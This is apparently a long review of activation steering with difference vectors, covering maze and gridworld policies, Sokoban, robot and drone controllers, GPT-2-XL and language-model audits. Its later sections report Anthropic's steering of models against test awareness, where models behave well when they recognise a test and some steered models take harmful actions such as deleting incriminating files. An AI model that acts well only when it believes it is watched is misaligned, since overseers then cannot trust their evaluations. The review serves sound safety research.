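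Some observations fit this explanation less well. Unusually large values in channel 55 attract the mouse more effectively than normal ones, which would be odd if detecting cheese were simply a matter of yes or no. The 6 × 6 network also sought cheese more when Turner added the vector, in at least one maze. According to Grietzer, the channels that follow the cheese are not interchangeable. Channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may start a cheese-seeking computation that is slightly different and applies under slightly different conditions.

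A reader of the March post asked why the group treated channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply represent where the cheese is. The group replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse toward a place, normally the cheese's location. By that definition, changing where the network locates the cheese changes its motivation. The reader accepted that such edits redirect the mouse, but doubted that they would reliably control a more capable agent, which might make complicated plans based on the altered belief. The group agreed, and said it was mainly interested in how training forms motivations.

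This disagreement is partly about words, but the resampling results are also relevant. When the group gave the eleven channels values from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went there. When the values came from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the mouse often ignored them, as it often ignores real cheese in such places. So the edit changed where the cheese appeared to be without changing the policy's preference for cheese near the corner, which a change of goal would have had to alter.

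The network's lack of memory is also a general reason to expect this result. The same picture always produces the same activation, so any difference vector reflects a difference between two pictures. Isolating a desire for cheese would require two cases in which the mouse sees the same thing but wants different things, which is impossible in this network. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient Steering* that a difference vector is zero at the moment of decision if both choices start from the same observation.

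The unwanted behaviour may arise later in the network. In July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found channels that seem to encode directions of movement. For example, when the cheese was in its usual region and channel 121 was highly active, the path to the cheese almost always led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases, but the cheese was usually in another direction.

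Setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The test used 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Only the edited policy found the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the unedited policy found it in 3.5%.

Unlike subtracting the cheese vector, this edit moved the policy toward the intended goal, but choosing it requires knowing where the cheese is. A mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner, so suppressing "go up" helps there. It would presumably hurt in mazes with the cheese at the top. The edit shows that the channel contributes to the fault, but it is not a general fix.

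### The conjecture about language models

The group was thinking about larger systems from the start. In their March post, Mini and colleagues proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that it is possible to "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model". With a language model, they suggested, one might run it on prompts that lead to nice completions and on prompts that don't, take the difference between the activations as a "niceness vector", and add that vector whenever the model runs.

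"Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network" cautions that the cheese vector might be mostly a neat trick for settings where one obvious feature affects the decision. It also asks whether deception could be subtracted from a sophisticated model in the same way, and answers, "Probably not. But maybe." Part of the researchers' optimism came from how little work the cheese vector had taken, since it was the first edit they tried, on the first network they loaded.

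Turner went further in his post of 31 March, arguing that if vectors combine as cleanly as the two in the maze, a modest number of them would allow a huge number of settings. With five strengths for each vector (strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out), ten vectors would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. But in the network he studied, neither maze vector had worked both when added and when subtracted, so he had not yet seen five usable strengths for any vector.

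He also listed what he couldn't explain, including why the edits didn't break the network's computation and why a vector for the top-right corner should carry over to a maze with different walls.

If the vectors mainly change what the network detects, going from cheese to deception is a large step. The group could remove the cheese from an image without changing anything else, but deception is not a distinct object in the input, and two prompts that differ in how deceptive the answer is will usually differ in other ways too. The maze experiments were a reason to try the method on language models, but they provided little evidence about how well it would work. The group published its first results on a language model, GPT-2-XL, on 13 May 2023.

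## 2023–2026: Whether difference vectors steer other policies

The cheese and top-right vectors worked on similar networks that all play the same game. In July 2026, Poupart and colleagues showed that difference vectors can fail completely on another policy, in a grid small enough that the reason is easy to see.

### A choice between two routes

Their agent starts on the left of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a goal on the right. The middle square is blocked, so the agent goes around it by the top or the bottom, and both routes take four moves. Training rewarded it only for reaching the goal. The resulting policy, a small network without memory, took the top route 43% of the time and the bottom route 57%.

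The group then tried to make the policy prefer one route. For the difference vector, they recorded the activations at every step of successful runs and subtracted the average for one route from the average for the other. They also tested fine-tuning, a random vector, two other steering methods and their own method, policy gradient steering. The table gives the percentage of runs that took the requested route. For the last two columns, each method had only one run per route to learn from.

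| Method | Top, 20 runs | Bottom, 20 runs | Top, 2 runs | Bottom, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43 | 57 | 43 | 57 |
| Random vector | 45 | 57 | 45 | 57 |
| Difference vector | 41 | 52 | 40 | 55 |
| K-Steer (uses a classifier) | 45 | 56 | 45 | 59 |
| COAST (described below) | 49 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning | 86 | 92 | 78 | 86 |
| Policy gradient steering | 82 | 83 | 82 | 83 |

At the starting square the difference is zero, because both routes begin with the same observation and the network has no memory. The agent chooses a route by randomly sampling an action, which doesn't affect the activation there. The full difference vector is nonzero because it averages over all steps, but only the squares that the agent reached after choosing contribute to it.

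Such a vector can even backfire, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the activation consists of three scores, one each for moving up, down and right, and the probability of each move is proportional to e raised to its score.

| Square | Top route | Bottom route |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| First corner | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Middle of the route | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
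| Last corner | (0, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Average | (0.25, 1.25, 2) | (1.25, 0.25, 2) |

The difference vector for the top route is (−1, 1, 0). Adding it at the start gives (0, 2, 0), which cuts the probability of going up from 42% to 11%. The vector points down because a run along the top ends with a move down.

Policy gradient steering instead computes

v = average of (G − b) ∇ log π(a | o).

G is the reward that follows an action (in this example, +1 for the top route and −1 for the bottom), b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the change in activation that most increases the probability of the action the agent took. At the starting square, this gradient is (0.58, −0.42, −0.16) for going up and (−0.42, 0.58, −0.16) for going down. Multiplying them by +1 and −1 and adding the results gives (1, −1, 0), the exact opposite of the difference vector.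 Adding this vector raises the probability of the upward move to 79%. The other squares contribute little, because the gradients for moving right cancel and the policy's move at the last corner already has a probability close to 1.

In the real gridworld comparison, the new method had a slight advantage because it edited both hidden layers, while the difference vector edited only the second. But the new method still reached 81% when the group restricted it to the second layer, so the extra layer doesn't explain the gap.

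The maze vectors didn't have this problem because Mini and colleagues compared activations on two different pictures, such as a maze with and without cheese, instead of sorting runs by what the mouse did. The activations therefore differed before the mouse had moved. The gridworld has no such pair, since nothing visible makes the agent prefer one route.

### Chess and football

Poupart and colleagues tested a difference vector only in the gridworld. Their chess and football results show what gradient-based vectors can do, but not whether difference vectors would have failed in those games.

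The chess policy was a network trained to predict the moves of human players rated about 1500. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), the group fitted a vector to 40 puzzles and scaled it to change the move probabilities by a small amount, a KL divergence of 0.1. On new puzzles, adding the matching vector multiplied the typical probability of the right move by about 1.5, and adding all three at once multiplied it by about 2.2.

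The three vectors probably have a lot in common, perhaps a general preference for tactical moves, so the gain from combining them may not support Turner's hope that vectors can be combined freely. The gain is suspiciously large, because if each vector had helped only with its own tactic, adding the other two would have brought no further improvement. The KL divergence also suggests overlap. For small edits it grows with the square of the edit's length, so three unrelated vectors should give about 0.3 and three identical ones about 0.9, and the measured value was 0.69.

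In simulated football, a vector meant to increase passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to 30 per match, while a random vector left them at 6. With vectors fitted to each team's own matches, completed passes rose from 49 to 64 for a second team but fell from 70 to 28 for a third. Vectors meant to help teams win the ball back changed no team's average by more than 6%. Each figure is based on averages over only five matches, and results varied widely between matches.

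### Steering a plan in Sokoban

An agent that plans ahead should be easier to steer than the gridworld agent, because its activations would contain information about a choice before it acts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Their agent has a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next.

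They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Unlike the gridworld vectors, these probes were trained on data from many boards, on which the agent's later moves depend on what it sees.

To steer the agent, they added a probe's weight vector for the desired answer to the 32 numbers that represent a square. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent for edits at each of the network's three layers.

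| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These edits also changed the plan that the probes decoded from the network, which suggests that the agent had adopted a new plan. The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones, so their success rates show how often simply disturbing the network is enough.

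Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, got much weaker results on difficult standard levels. Plain addition wasn't enough, so they raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a set value and brought the scores for the other directions to zero. Even so, the edit changed a box's direction as intended in only 49% of cases, and the agent's direction in 7%.

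The probe for the agent's direction was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 72 out of 100, so this is another case of a direction that predicts behaviour without controlling it. Bush and colleagues probably achieved their higher rate of 90–99% partly because their designed levels remain solvable by the long route, whereas on a hard level most changes of direction make the solution worse. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. They suspected that the unedited activations for other squares still contradicted the new plan.

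### An agent with several targets

Steering one policy doesn't show where to edit another, even when the games are similar. The maze policy has channels dedicated to the cheese, but the policy for the Procgen game Heist uses the same channels for all its targets, which are a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, in that order.

Researchers studying this policy found that strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and moved toward zero as it collected each item. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. They called this pattern spatial gating. To test whether the pattern influences the agent, they used a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one target in each arm. When they set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although it could still walk anywhere.

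Vectors for or against a particular target, computed as in the cheese experiment, steered this agent much less effectively than the cruder method of adding the same constant to every activation in a layer. Without this edit, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. With +4.8 added, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 added, it went for the red key 52% of the time.

Adding a positive constant may work because it makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. This doesn't explain why a negative constant leads to the red key, and the researchers couldn't predict which target a given constant would produce. Most of the results come from one saved version of a network with five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) read a Sokoban agent's plan directly from individual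 channels, so networks don't always use shared channels.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output robot movements. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered these models using recordings of 15 runs per task, sorted into successes and failures.

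COAST doesn't compare the averages of the two groups. It subtracts each group's own average and measures how much the remaining activations vary in each direction. A direction with variance λ gets the weight λ/(λ + c), where c is a constant, so the weight is near 1 for large variation and near 0 for small. If the two groups vary along the same axes, the method combines the weight s from successful runs and the weight f from failed runs into

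m = 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1).

If successful runs vary a lot in one direction and failed runs don't (s = 0.9, f = 0.1), m is 0.82. If both vary a lot in another direction (s = f = 0.9), m is 0.10. While the robot acts, COAST multiplies the activation's component in each direction by 1 − β + βm. With β = 0.3, this factor is 0.95 for the first direction and 0.73 for the second. The method is therefore more like a partial projection than like adding a vector.

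The table shows average success rates, in percent, on simulated tasks. The COAST column shows results for the version that applies the same edit at every stage of generating an action.

| Tasks and policy | No edit | Difference vector | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 40 | 42 | 55 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 59 | 62 | 75 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 32 | 36 | 45 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 43 | 47 | 76 |
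| MetaWorld (10 tasks), π0.5 | 69 | 79 | 94 |
| MetaWorld (10 tasks), π0-FAST | 71 | 71 | 82 |

Difference vectors thus helped a little in most cases. Miao and colleagues attribute COAST's advantage to the activations, in which several directions, not just one, distinguish success from failure. For MetaWorld and LIBERO, they used partly trained models because fully trained ones rarely fail, so the largest gains come from policies that would not be deployed in practice.

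COAST did less well when Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in *SteerAct* as a baseline for their own method. Across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks, it changed the average success rate by between −0.6 and +3.0 percentage points. On real robots, success fell from 31% to 21%, although with about 90 trials per method this drop could be due to chance. The version they tested learns only from successful runs, and had been weaker than the full method on LIBERO in the original tests.

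Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that timing is a large part of the problem. SteerAct adds a multiple of one fixed direction taken from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. It adds the direction only when the corresponding feature's recent ups and downs resemble those in failed runs. On eight tasks, this raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%. When they steered throughout instead, success was 22.4%, slightly worse than without steering.

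A plain difference vector worked well for switching on a single mode of behaviour. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera but only 3% with a fisheye camera. They took the average activation for reasoning, subtracted the average for moving directly, and added the result at one layer while the model produced its first output token.

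The model reasoned in 20% of decisions with a coefficient of 0.5, 55% with 1, 90% with 2 and 100% with 4. Random vectors never raised the rate above 3%. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction controls whether the model reasons.

The evidence that steering improves navigation is weaker. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4% on a real robot, but the model ran unsteered first, and a person switched on the vector only after seeing it fail. The higher figure therefore includes runs that got a second chance. Makowski and colleagues report no comparison in which the robot kept trying without the vector or with a random one.

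### Steering a group of robots

Some behaviours need an edit that changes over time, which a fixed vector cannot provide. A drone holding its place in a formation, for example, has to move left at some moments and right at others. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second policy to choose the edit at every step. An earlier method for drones, *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), aimed to reduce collisions by replacing activations judged unsafe.

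The original policy flies each of eight drones to its goal while avoiding obstacles, and its weights stay fixed. The steering policy replaces selected features ℓ of a sparse autoencoder with

ℓ′ = mℓ + c,

choosing m and c from the drone's situation, including its position relative to its teammates. Reinforcement learning trains the steering policy with a reward for the new behaviour.

Das and colleagues compared this with adding a fixed feature direction and with an offline probe whose edit depends on the current activation. Velocity error is in metres per second, and formation error is the average relative error in the distances between drones.

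| Method | Velocity error | Formation error | Formation flights without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.322 | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed direction | 0.305 | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Probe-based edit | 0.294 | 0.315 | 95.8% |
| Learned, c only | 0.129 | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned, m and c | 0.085 | 0.086 | 98.5% |

The fixed direction made formations worse and caused many collisions, while learned additions that changed at every step nearly solved the task. Multiplying the features as well as adding to them made flying safe again. In a third test, the learned edits cut the drones' exposure to surveillance cameras by about two-thirds, even though the original policy had never encountered cameras. The steering policy received information about the cameras, so the original network didn't have to contain this behaviour already. The method is closer to training a new controller that acts through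 the old one than to finding a vector.

Feedback also helps with simpler aims. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a fixed steering strength forced a trade-off between steering a robot's movements and completing its task. It also found that adjusting the strength with a standard feedback controller reduced this trade-off.

### When to expect a difference vector to work

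Adding a difference vector v can change a policy's choice of action only if, when the agent chooses, v has a substantial component along g, the gradient of the log-odds of one action over another with respect to the activation. Subtracting the average activation for one set of inputs from the average for another doesn't ensure this. The two sets must produce different activations before the agent chooses, and the later layers must use that difference to choose.

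The sign of g·v also has to be right at every step where the vector is active. This is plausible for a lasting preference or for starting to reason, but not for holding a formation. If the sign varies between steps, steering requires either a rule for when to apply the vector or a new vector at each step.

Researchers can check both requirements before steering by computing g·v on a sample of real decisions. A large value with a consistent sign predicts only the immediate effect of a small edit. The agent must also be able to carry out the alternative. If it can replan, as in Sokoban, the edit may have to continue until the agent can no longer reverse its choice.

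## 2015–2026: Vector steering of text models and its use in safety work

Like a policy, a language model runs repeatedly, and each word it writes becomes part of its next input. This caused trouble for early attempts to control text with a latent vector, because the model could often predict the next word from the previous ones without relying on the vector, whereas an image generator has only the vector to work from.

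### Sentences from a latent space

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a variational autoencoder (VAE) for sentences. The encoder turned a sentence into a latent vector z, and the decoder rebuilt the sentence one word at a time. In almost every training run, the decoder learned to ignore z. The encoder then gave every sentence the same mean and spread, which brings the VAE's penalty to zero.

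Phasing in the penalty gradually helped, as did hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder so that it had to use z. Even so, z contributed little. On a standard collection of text, it lowered the average negative log probability of a sentence from 100 to 99, but the penalty added 2. z was much more useful when all the earlier words were hidden and the decoder had nothing else to rely on. It then lowered the total, including the penalty, from 135 to 125.

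The group then moved z in a straight line between the latent vectors of two sentences. At the points in between, an ordinary autoencoder produced nonsense such as "horses are to buy any groceries", while the variational version produced only grammatical sentences. But z mostly encoded length and grammar. Sentences with opposite sentiments, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar latent vectors, so this space was an unpromising place to look for a sentiment vector.

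### A single unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a control for sentiment in a plain language model with no separate latent vector. They trained a recurrent network for about a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network represented the preceding text with 4,096 units, and the value of one closely tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

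The unit also influenced what the network wrote. The network produced reviews with sentences like "Best hammock ever!" when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 throughout, and complaints when they fixed it at −1. The control was imperfect, since some negative reviews also contained praise. The evidence is a page of random samples, with no count of how often the edit worked.

Fixing the value of one unit is the same kind of edit that Policy Dissection later made in robots. It works only if the network has a unit that represents the property. That is plausible for sentiment in a network trained only on reviews, but there was no reason to expect a unit for every property someone might want to change.

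### Steering vectors found by optimization

Later methods instead searched for the change to make to a model's activations. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust a language model's activations as it generated text. Turner and colleagues call it an early antecedent of their method.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make a finished model write a particular sentence. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector z, added it to a hidden layer, and adjusted z by gradient descent to maximize

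log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) + …,

while the model's weights stayed fixed.

Adding z in the middle of the network at every step reproduced the sentences perfectly, and adding it only at the first step worked almost as well. Overlap with the target sentence, scored from 0 to 100, was 99 to 100 for vectors added in the middle layers, but only 34 for vectors added to the word embeddings and 7 for vectors added just before the output.

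This shows how much a vector can force a model to do, but it is weak evidence about how the model normally works, because the search could pick any vector. In an experiment closer to the smile vector, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from restaurant and business reviews, and computed the difference vector between the two groups. Adding a multiple of this difference to a new sentence's own vector could reverse the sentence's sentiment. With a coefficient of 1 or less, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same, but with 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty".

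In the other direction, a coefficient of 1.5 turned "the taste is excellent!" into a string of repetitions about bitter taste, while 2 gave the fluent "the taste is unpleasant". Higher coefficients often made the model repeat itself. Overall, the arithmetic did about as well as autoencoders designed to change a text's style, but worse than methods borrowed from machine translation. It also required a separate search for every sentence.

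### Adding a pair of prompts to GPT-2-XL

In May 2023, members of the maze group computed a steering vector for GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, without having to search for it. They ran the model on two short prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

GPT-2-XL splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers for each one. Its 48 layers update these vectors in turn. At each position, the group subtracted one prompt's vector from the other's and added a multiple of the difference to the vector at the same position in the user's text. Because the prompts "Love" and "Hate" are so short, this directly changes the vectors of only one or two tokens near the beginning. It affects later tokens indirectly, because each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it.

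Adding this vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5 made the model continue "I hate you because" with compliments. The group usually picked the best of three completions for such examples, which makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it was. A random vector about as long as the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had little visible effect, which suggests that the direction matters.

The group tested the wedding vector, made from the word "weddings" minus a blank space, more carefully. They had GPT-4 write about trends in the wedding industry and in shipping, and measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted each sentence. They compared adding the vector before layer 16 with placing the word "weddings" in front of the text. The table gives the perplexity after each change divided by the perplexity before it, so a number below 1 means better predictions.

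| Change | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Word placed in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector made wedding text more likely without making the model worse at predicting other text. Inserting the single word raised the likelihood of wedding text nearly as much, but it made the model's other predictions worse. Adding the vector is therefore not equivalent to inserting a word. The comparison is weak evidence about whether steering beats prompting because, as the group pointed out, a person who wanted the model to talk about weddings would write an instruction.

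In the later paper, Turner and colleagues repeated the perplexity test on 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and got a similar result. They also found that steering at layer 6, the most effective layer, raised the share of completions containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to more than 90%. In the earlier test, however, adding the vector before layer 9 had clearly worsened predictions about shipping, so the layer where a vector has the largest effect is not necessarily the best place to use it.

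### What didn't work

The group tried for about an hour to find a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French, but failed. They subtracted the activations for "My name is" from those for "Je m'appelle". The steered model kept writing in English and described an "appel" as a kind of animal. The vector had apparently captured the specific words rather than the language, which is the weakness of using a single pair of phrases. Steering the model into French may still have been possible, since Shih and colleagues later steered a different model to translate English into Spanish.

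Small changes in wording could also matter. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the output angry, but the same pair in lower case had little effect, even though its vector was of similar length. Adding "Love" without subtracting anything didn't make the output loving. Adding a vector could push the model toward a topic or tone, but it couldn't give the model an instruction. When the group tried to make the model follow the word "goose" with a certain phrase, the model produced gibberish about geese.

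Even when steering worked, it reduced the quality of the text. On prompts that tend to produce offensive text, Turner and colleagues reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, another language model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and the text became less relevant to the prompt. Both scores changed less for the newer LLaMA-3, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

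### Properties named in words

The formula was the same as for the cheese vector, but researchers could now specify a property in words, whereas the maze had required two pictures that differed in one visible object. They wrote down what they wanted more of and less of, so they could target properties without any visible form, such as honesty or an intention to harm. They didn't need labelled data or a classifier either.

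The disadvantage of comparing two prompts is that researchers have less control over the comparison. White could balance smiling faces by gender because CelebA had labels for both, but nobody has a complete list of what differs between two prompts.

The group acknowledged that such vectors might allow only minor changes of style. At about the same time, another group with similar aims developed a method called ITI, which steers a model toward true statements by adding vectors to selected parts of its layers. Turner and colleagues describe that work as independent of theirs. The safety use of steering in language models therefore dates from 2023, although Subramani and colleagues had added vectors to GPT-2 in 2022.

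### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced "persona vectors" for unwanted character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

The method starts with pairs of instructions to the model. The instructions reproduced in *Steering at the Source* (2026) include one to be malicious and another to be ethical and helpful. The model answers a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which follows the same procedure for sycophancy and hallucination, describes the remaining steps. A judge assesses, in separate prompts, whether each answer is coherent and whether it shows the trait. After filtering, the method computes a difference vector at each layer from the answers with the trait and those without it.

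Unlike the GPT-2-XL experiment, this method averages over many answers and checks that the model showed the trait. The vector still includes any differences that always accompany the trait.

Researchers can use such a vector to measure the trait or to bring it out. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses one to bring out the trait, because behaviour that is rare in ordinary use is hard to study by waiting for it to occur.

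### Testing whether a model behaves well only in tests

Anthropic now also uses difference vectors in its pre-release audits of models. One concern is that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Asking the model isn't a reliable check, since it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. One vector came from the difference between a sentence about an AI undergoing a test and a sentence about an AI talking with a user. Others were features from a sparse autoencoder. The auditors steered the model against each vector in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence.

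Without steering, the model took no harmful actions, and in over 80% of the scenarios it said it might be in a test. All the vectors made it say this less often, and some also led it to take harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features of the same size led to no harmful actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

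These results are reasonable evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests, though the effect was small and varied between tests. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, no edit led to any harmful action. Where steering did change behaviour, it may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in one case, where the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it. The auditors chose each steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without serious damage, and left out transcripts that a classifier had marked as garbled.

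Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports a similar experiment with better controls. The auditors used three difference vectors related to testing and five more from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They subtracted each vector in 200 scenarios.

Only one of the three, a vector for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. The vectors from ordinary sentences also affected misaligned behaviour, by a comparable or smaller amount, so the increase on its own is weak evidence. The drop in remarks about testing is more convincing, because the ordinary vectors didn't consistently raise or lower them. In the transcripts where steering had the largest effect, the model often noted a concern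 in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. The auditors suggest that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

Steering the model against its awareness of being graded, which had increased during training, changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

### Measuring awareness without changing it

The auditors also used the same three vectors to find out which audits the model could tell apart from real work. For each transcript, they took 300 tokens from the model's own output, found the highest score along each vector, and compared these scores with those from real coding sessions inside the company.

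By this measure, audits based on real coding sessions looked much like the sessions themselves. But two other measures showed markedly more awareness of being tested in the audits than in real sessions. One used a second network to put the activations into words, and the other asked the model how likely it was that the session was a test. All three measures rose when a scenario was more suspicious, so each probably captures something real, but the correlations between them were small. A low score along a difference vector is therefore not enough to conclude that a model believes a situation is real.

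A vector may also change traits other than the intended one. Anthropic cites outside researchers who found that the vector for testing versus conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and its own experiments supported this. White's smile vector had the same problem because it also changed gender, but a change in friendliness is harder to see in a transcript than a change in a face.

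### Steering as a hidden safeguard

Anthropic also planned to use steering in Fable 5, a model for the public. According to the original announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, the model would become less effective when a user asked for help building frontier language models. The methods listed were steering vectors, prompt changes and light fine-tuning, and users would not see that a safeguard was active.

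The edit in this plan was meant to cause a loss of ability, which is normally an unwanted side effect. On 11 June, Anthropic changed the system card to replace this plan with a different safeguard, which passes such requests to another model.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

For ordinary control of a model's output, simpler methods usually work better than steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model trained to follow instructions. Most methods learned each concept from 144 examples. The edited model then answered ordinary requests, and a second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

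The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it more than it would lower a simple average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the request gets 2, 2 and 0, for an overall score of 0.

The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

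| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference vectors were among the best ways to detect a concept but were poor at steering a model to produce it. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but steered even worse, as Shafran and Geva's results would suggest. The fourth row also helps explain why audits use difference vectors to measure as well as to steer.

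Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference vectors scored about 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this result would be expected if larger models are better at following instructions. Differences in that ability may also explain why steering did better than prompting in Turner and colleagues' toxicity test, where prompting raised toxicity from 0.134 to 0.200 in OPT, a model not trained to follow instructions.

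Wu and colleagues found that increasing the coefficient made answers less relevant for every steering method they tested. In the later layers, it generally also made the concept more prominent. In the earlier layers, the concept's prominence rose and then fell, so increasing the coefficient past the peak reduced both prominence and relevance.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the result for sparse autoencoders. They argue that the features were poorly labelled, and they relabelled them using posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, whose users tag posts by topic. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. With features chosen this way and a separate steering strength for each, steering came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

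But Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Their result shows that some features steer well, though not that a good feature exists for any given concept, which *AxBench* came closer to measuring.

The success of prompting matters less for audits, because a model told that it isn't in a test might not believe it and might even become suspicious. The loss of ability matters more, since an auditor has to know whether a model misbehaved because it no longer recognized the test or because the edit had damaged its judgement. In the 2026 audit, Anthropic kept the edits weak enough that output quality hardly suffered, and at that strength two of the three vectors had only small and inconsistent effects.

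## What delayed the use of vector steering in safety research

By the end of 2015, researchers were adding difference vectors in the latent spaces of image generators. The maze group published the same kind of experiment on a trained policy in March 2023 and on a language model that May. The length of the delay depends on which of these experiments you think should have happened earlier, and on when what that experiment required became available.

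### When the experiments became possible

| Ingredient | Available from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors for words | 2013 | king − man + woman |
| Hardware for networks larger than the maze policy | 2014 | VGG-19, with about 40 times as many weights |
| Difference vectors averaged over labelled images | 2015 | Attribute vectors of Larsen and colleagues |
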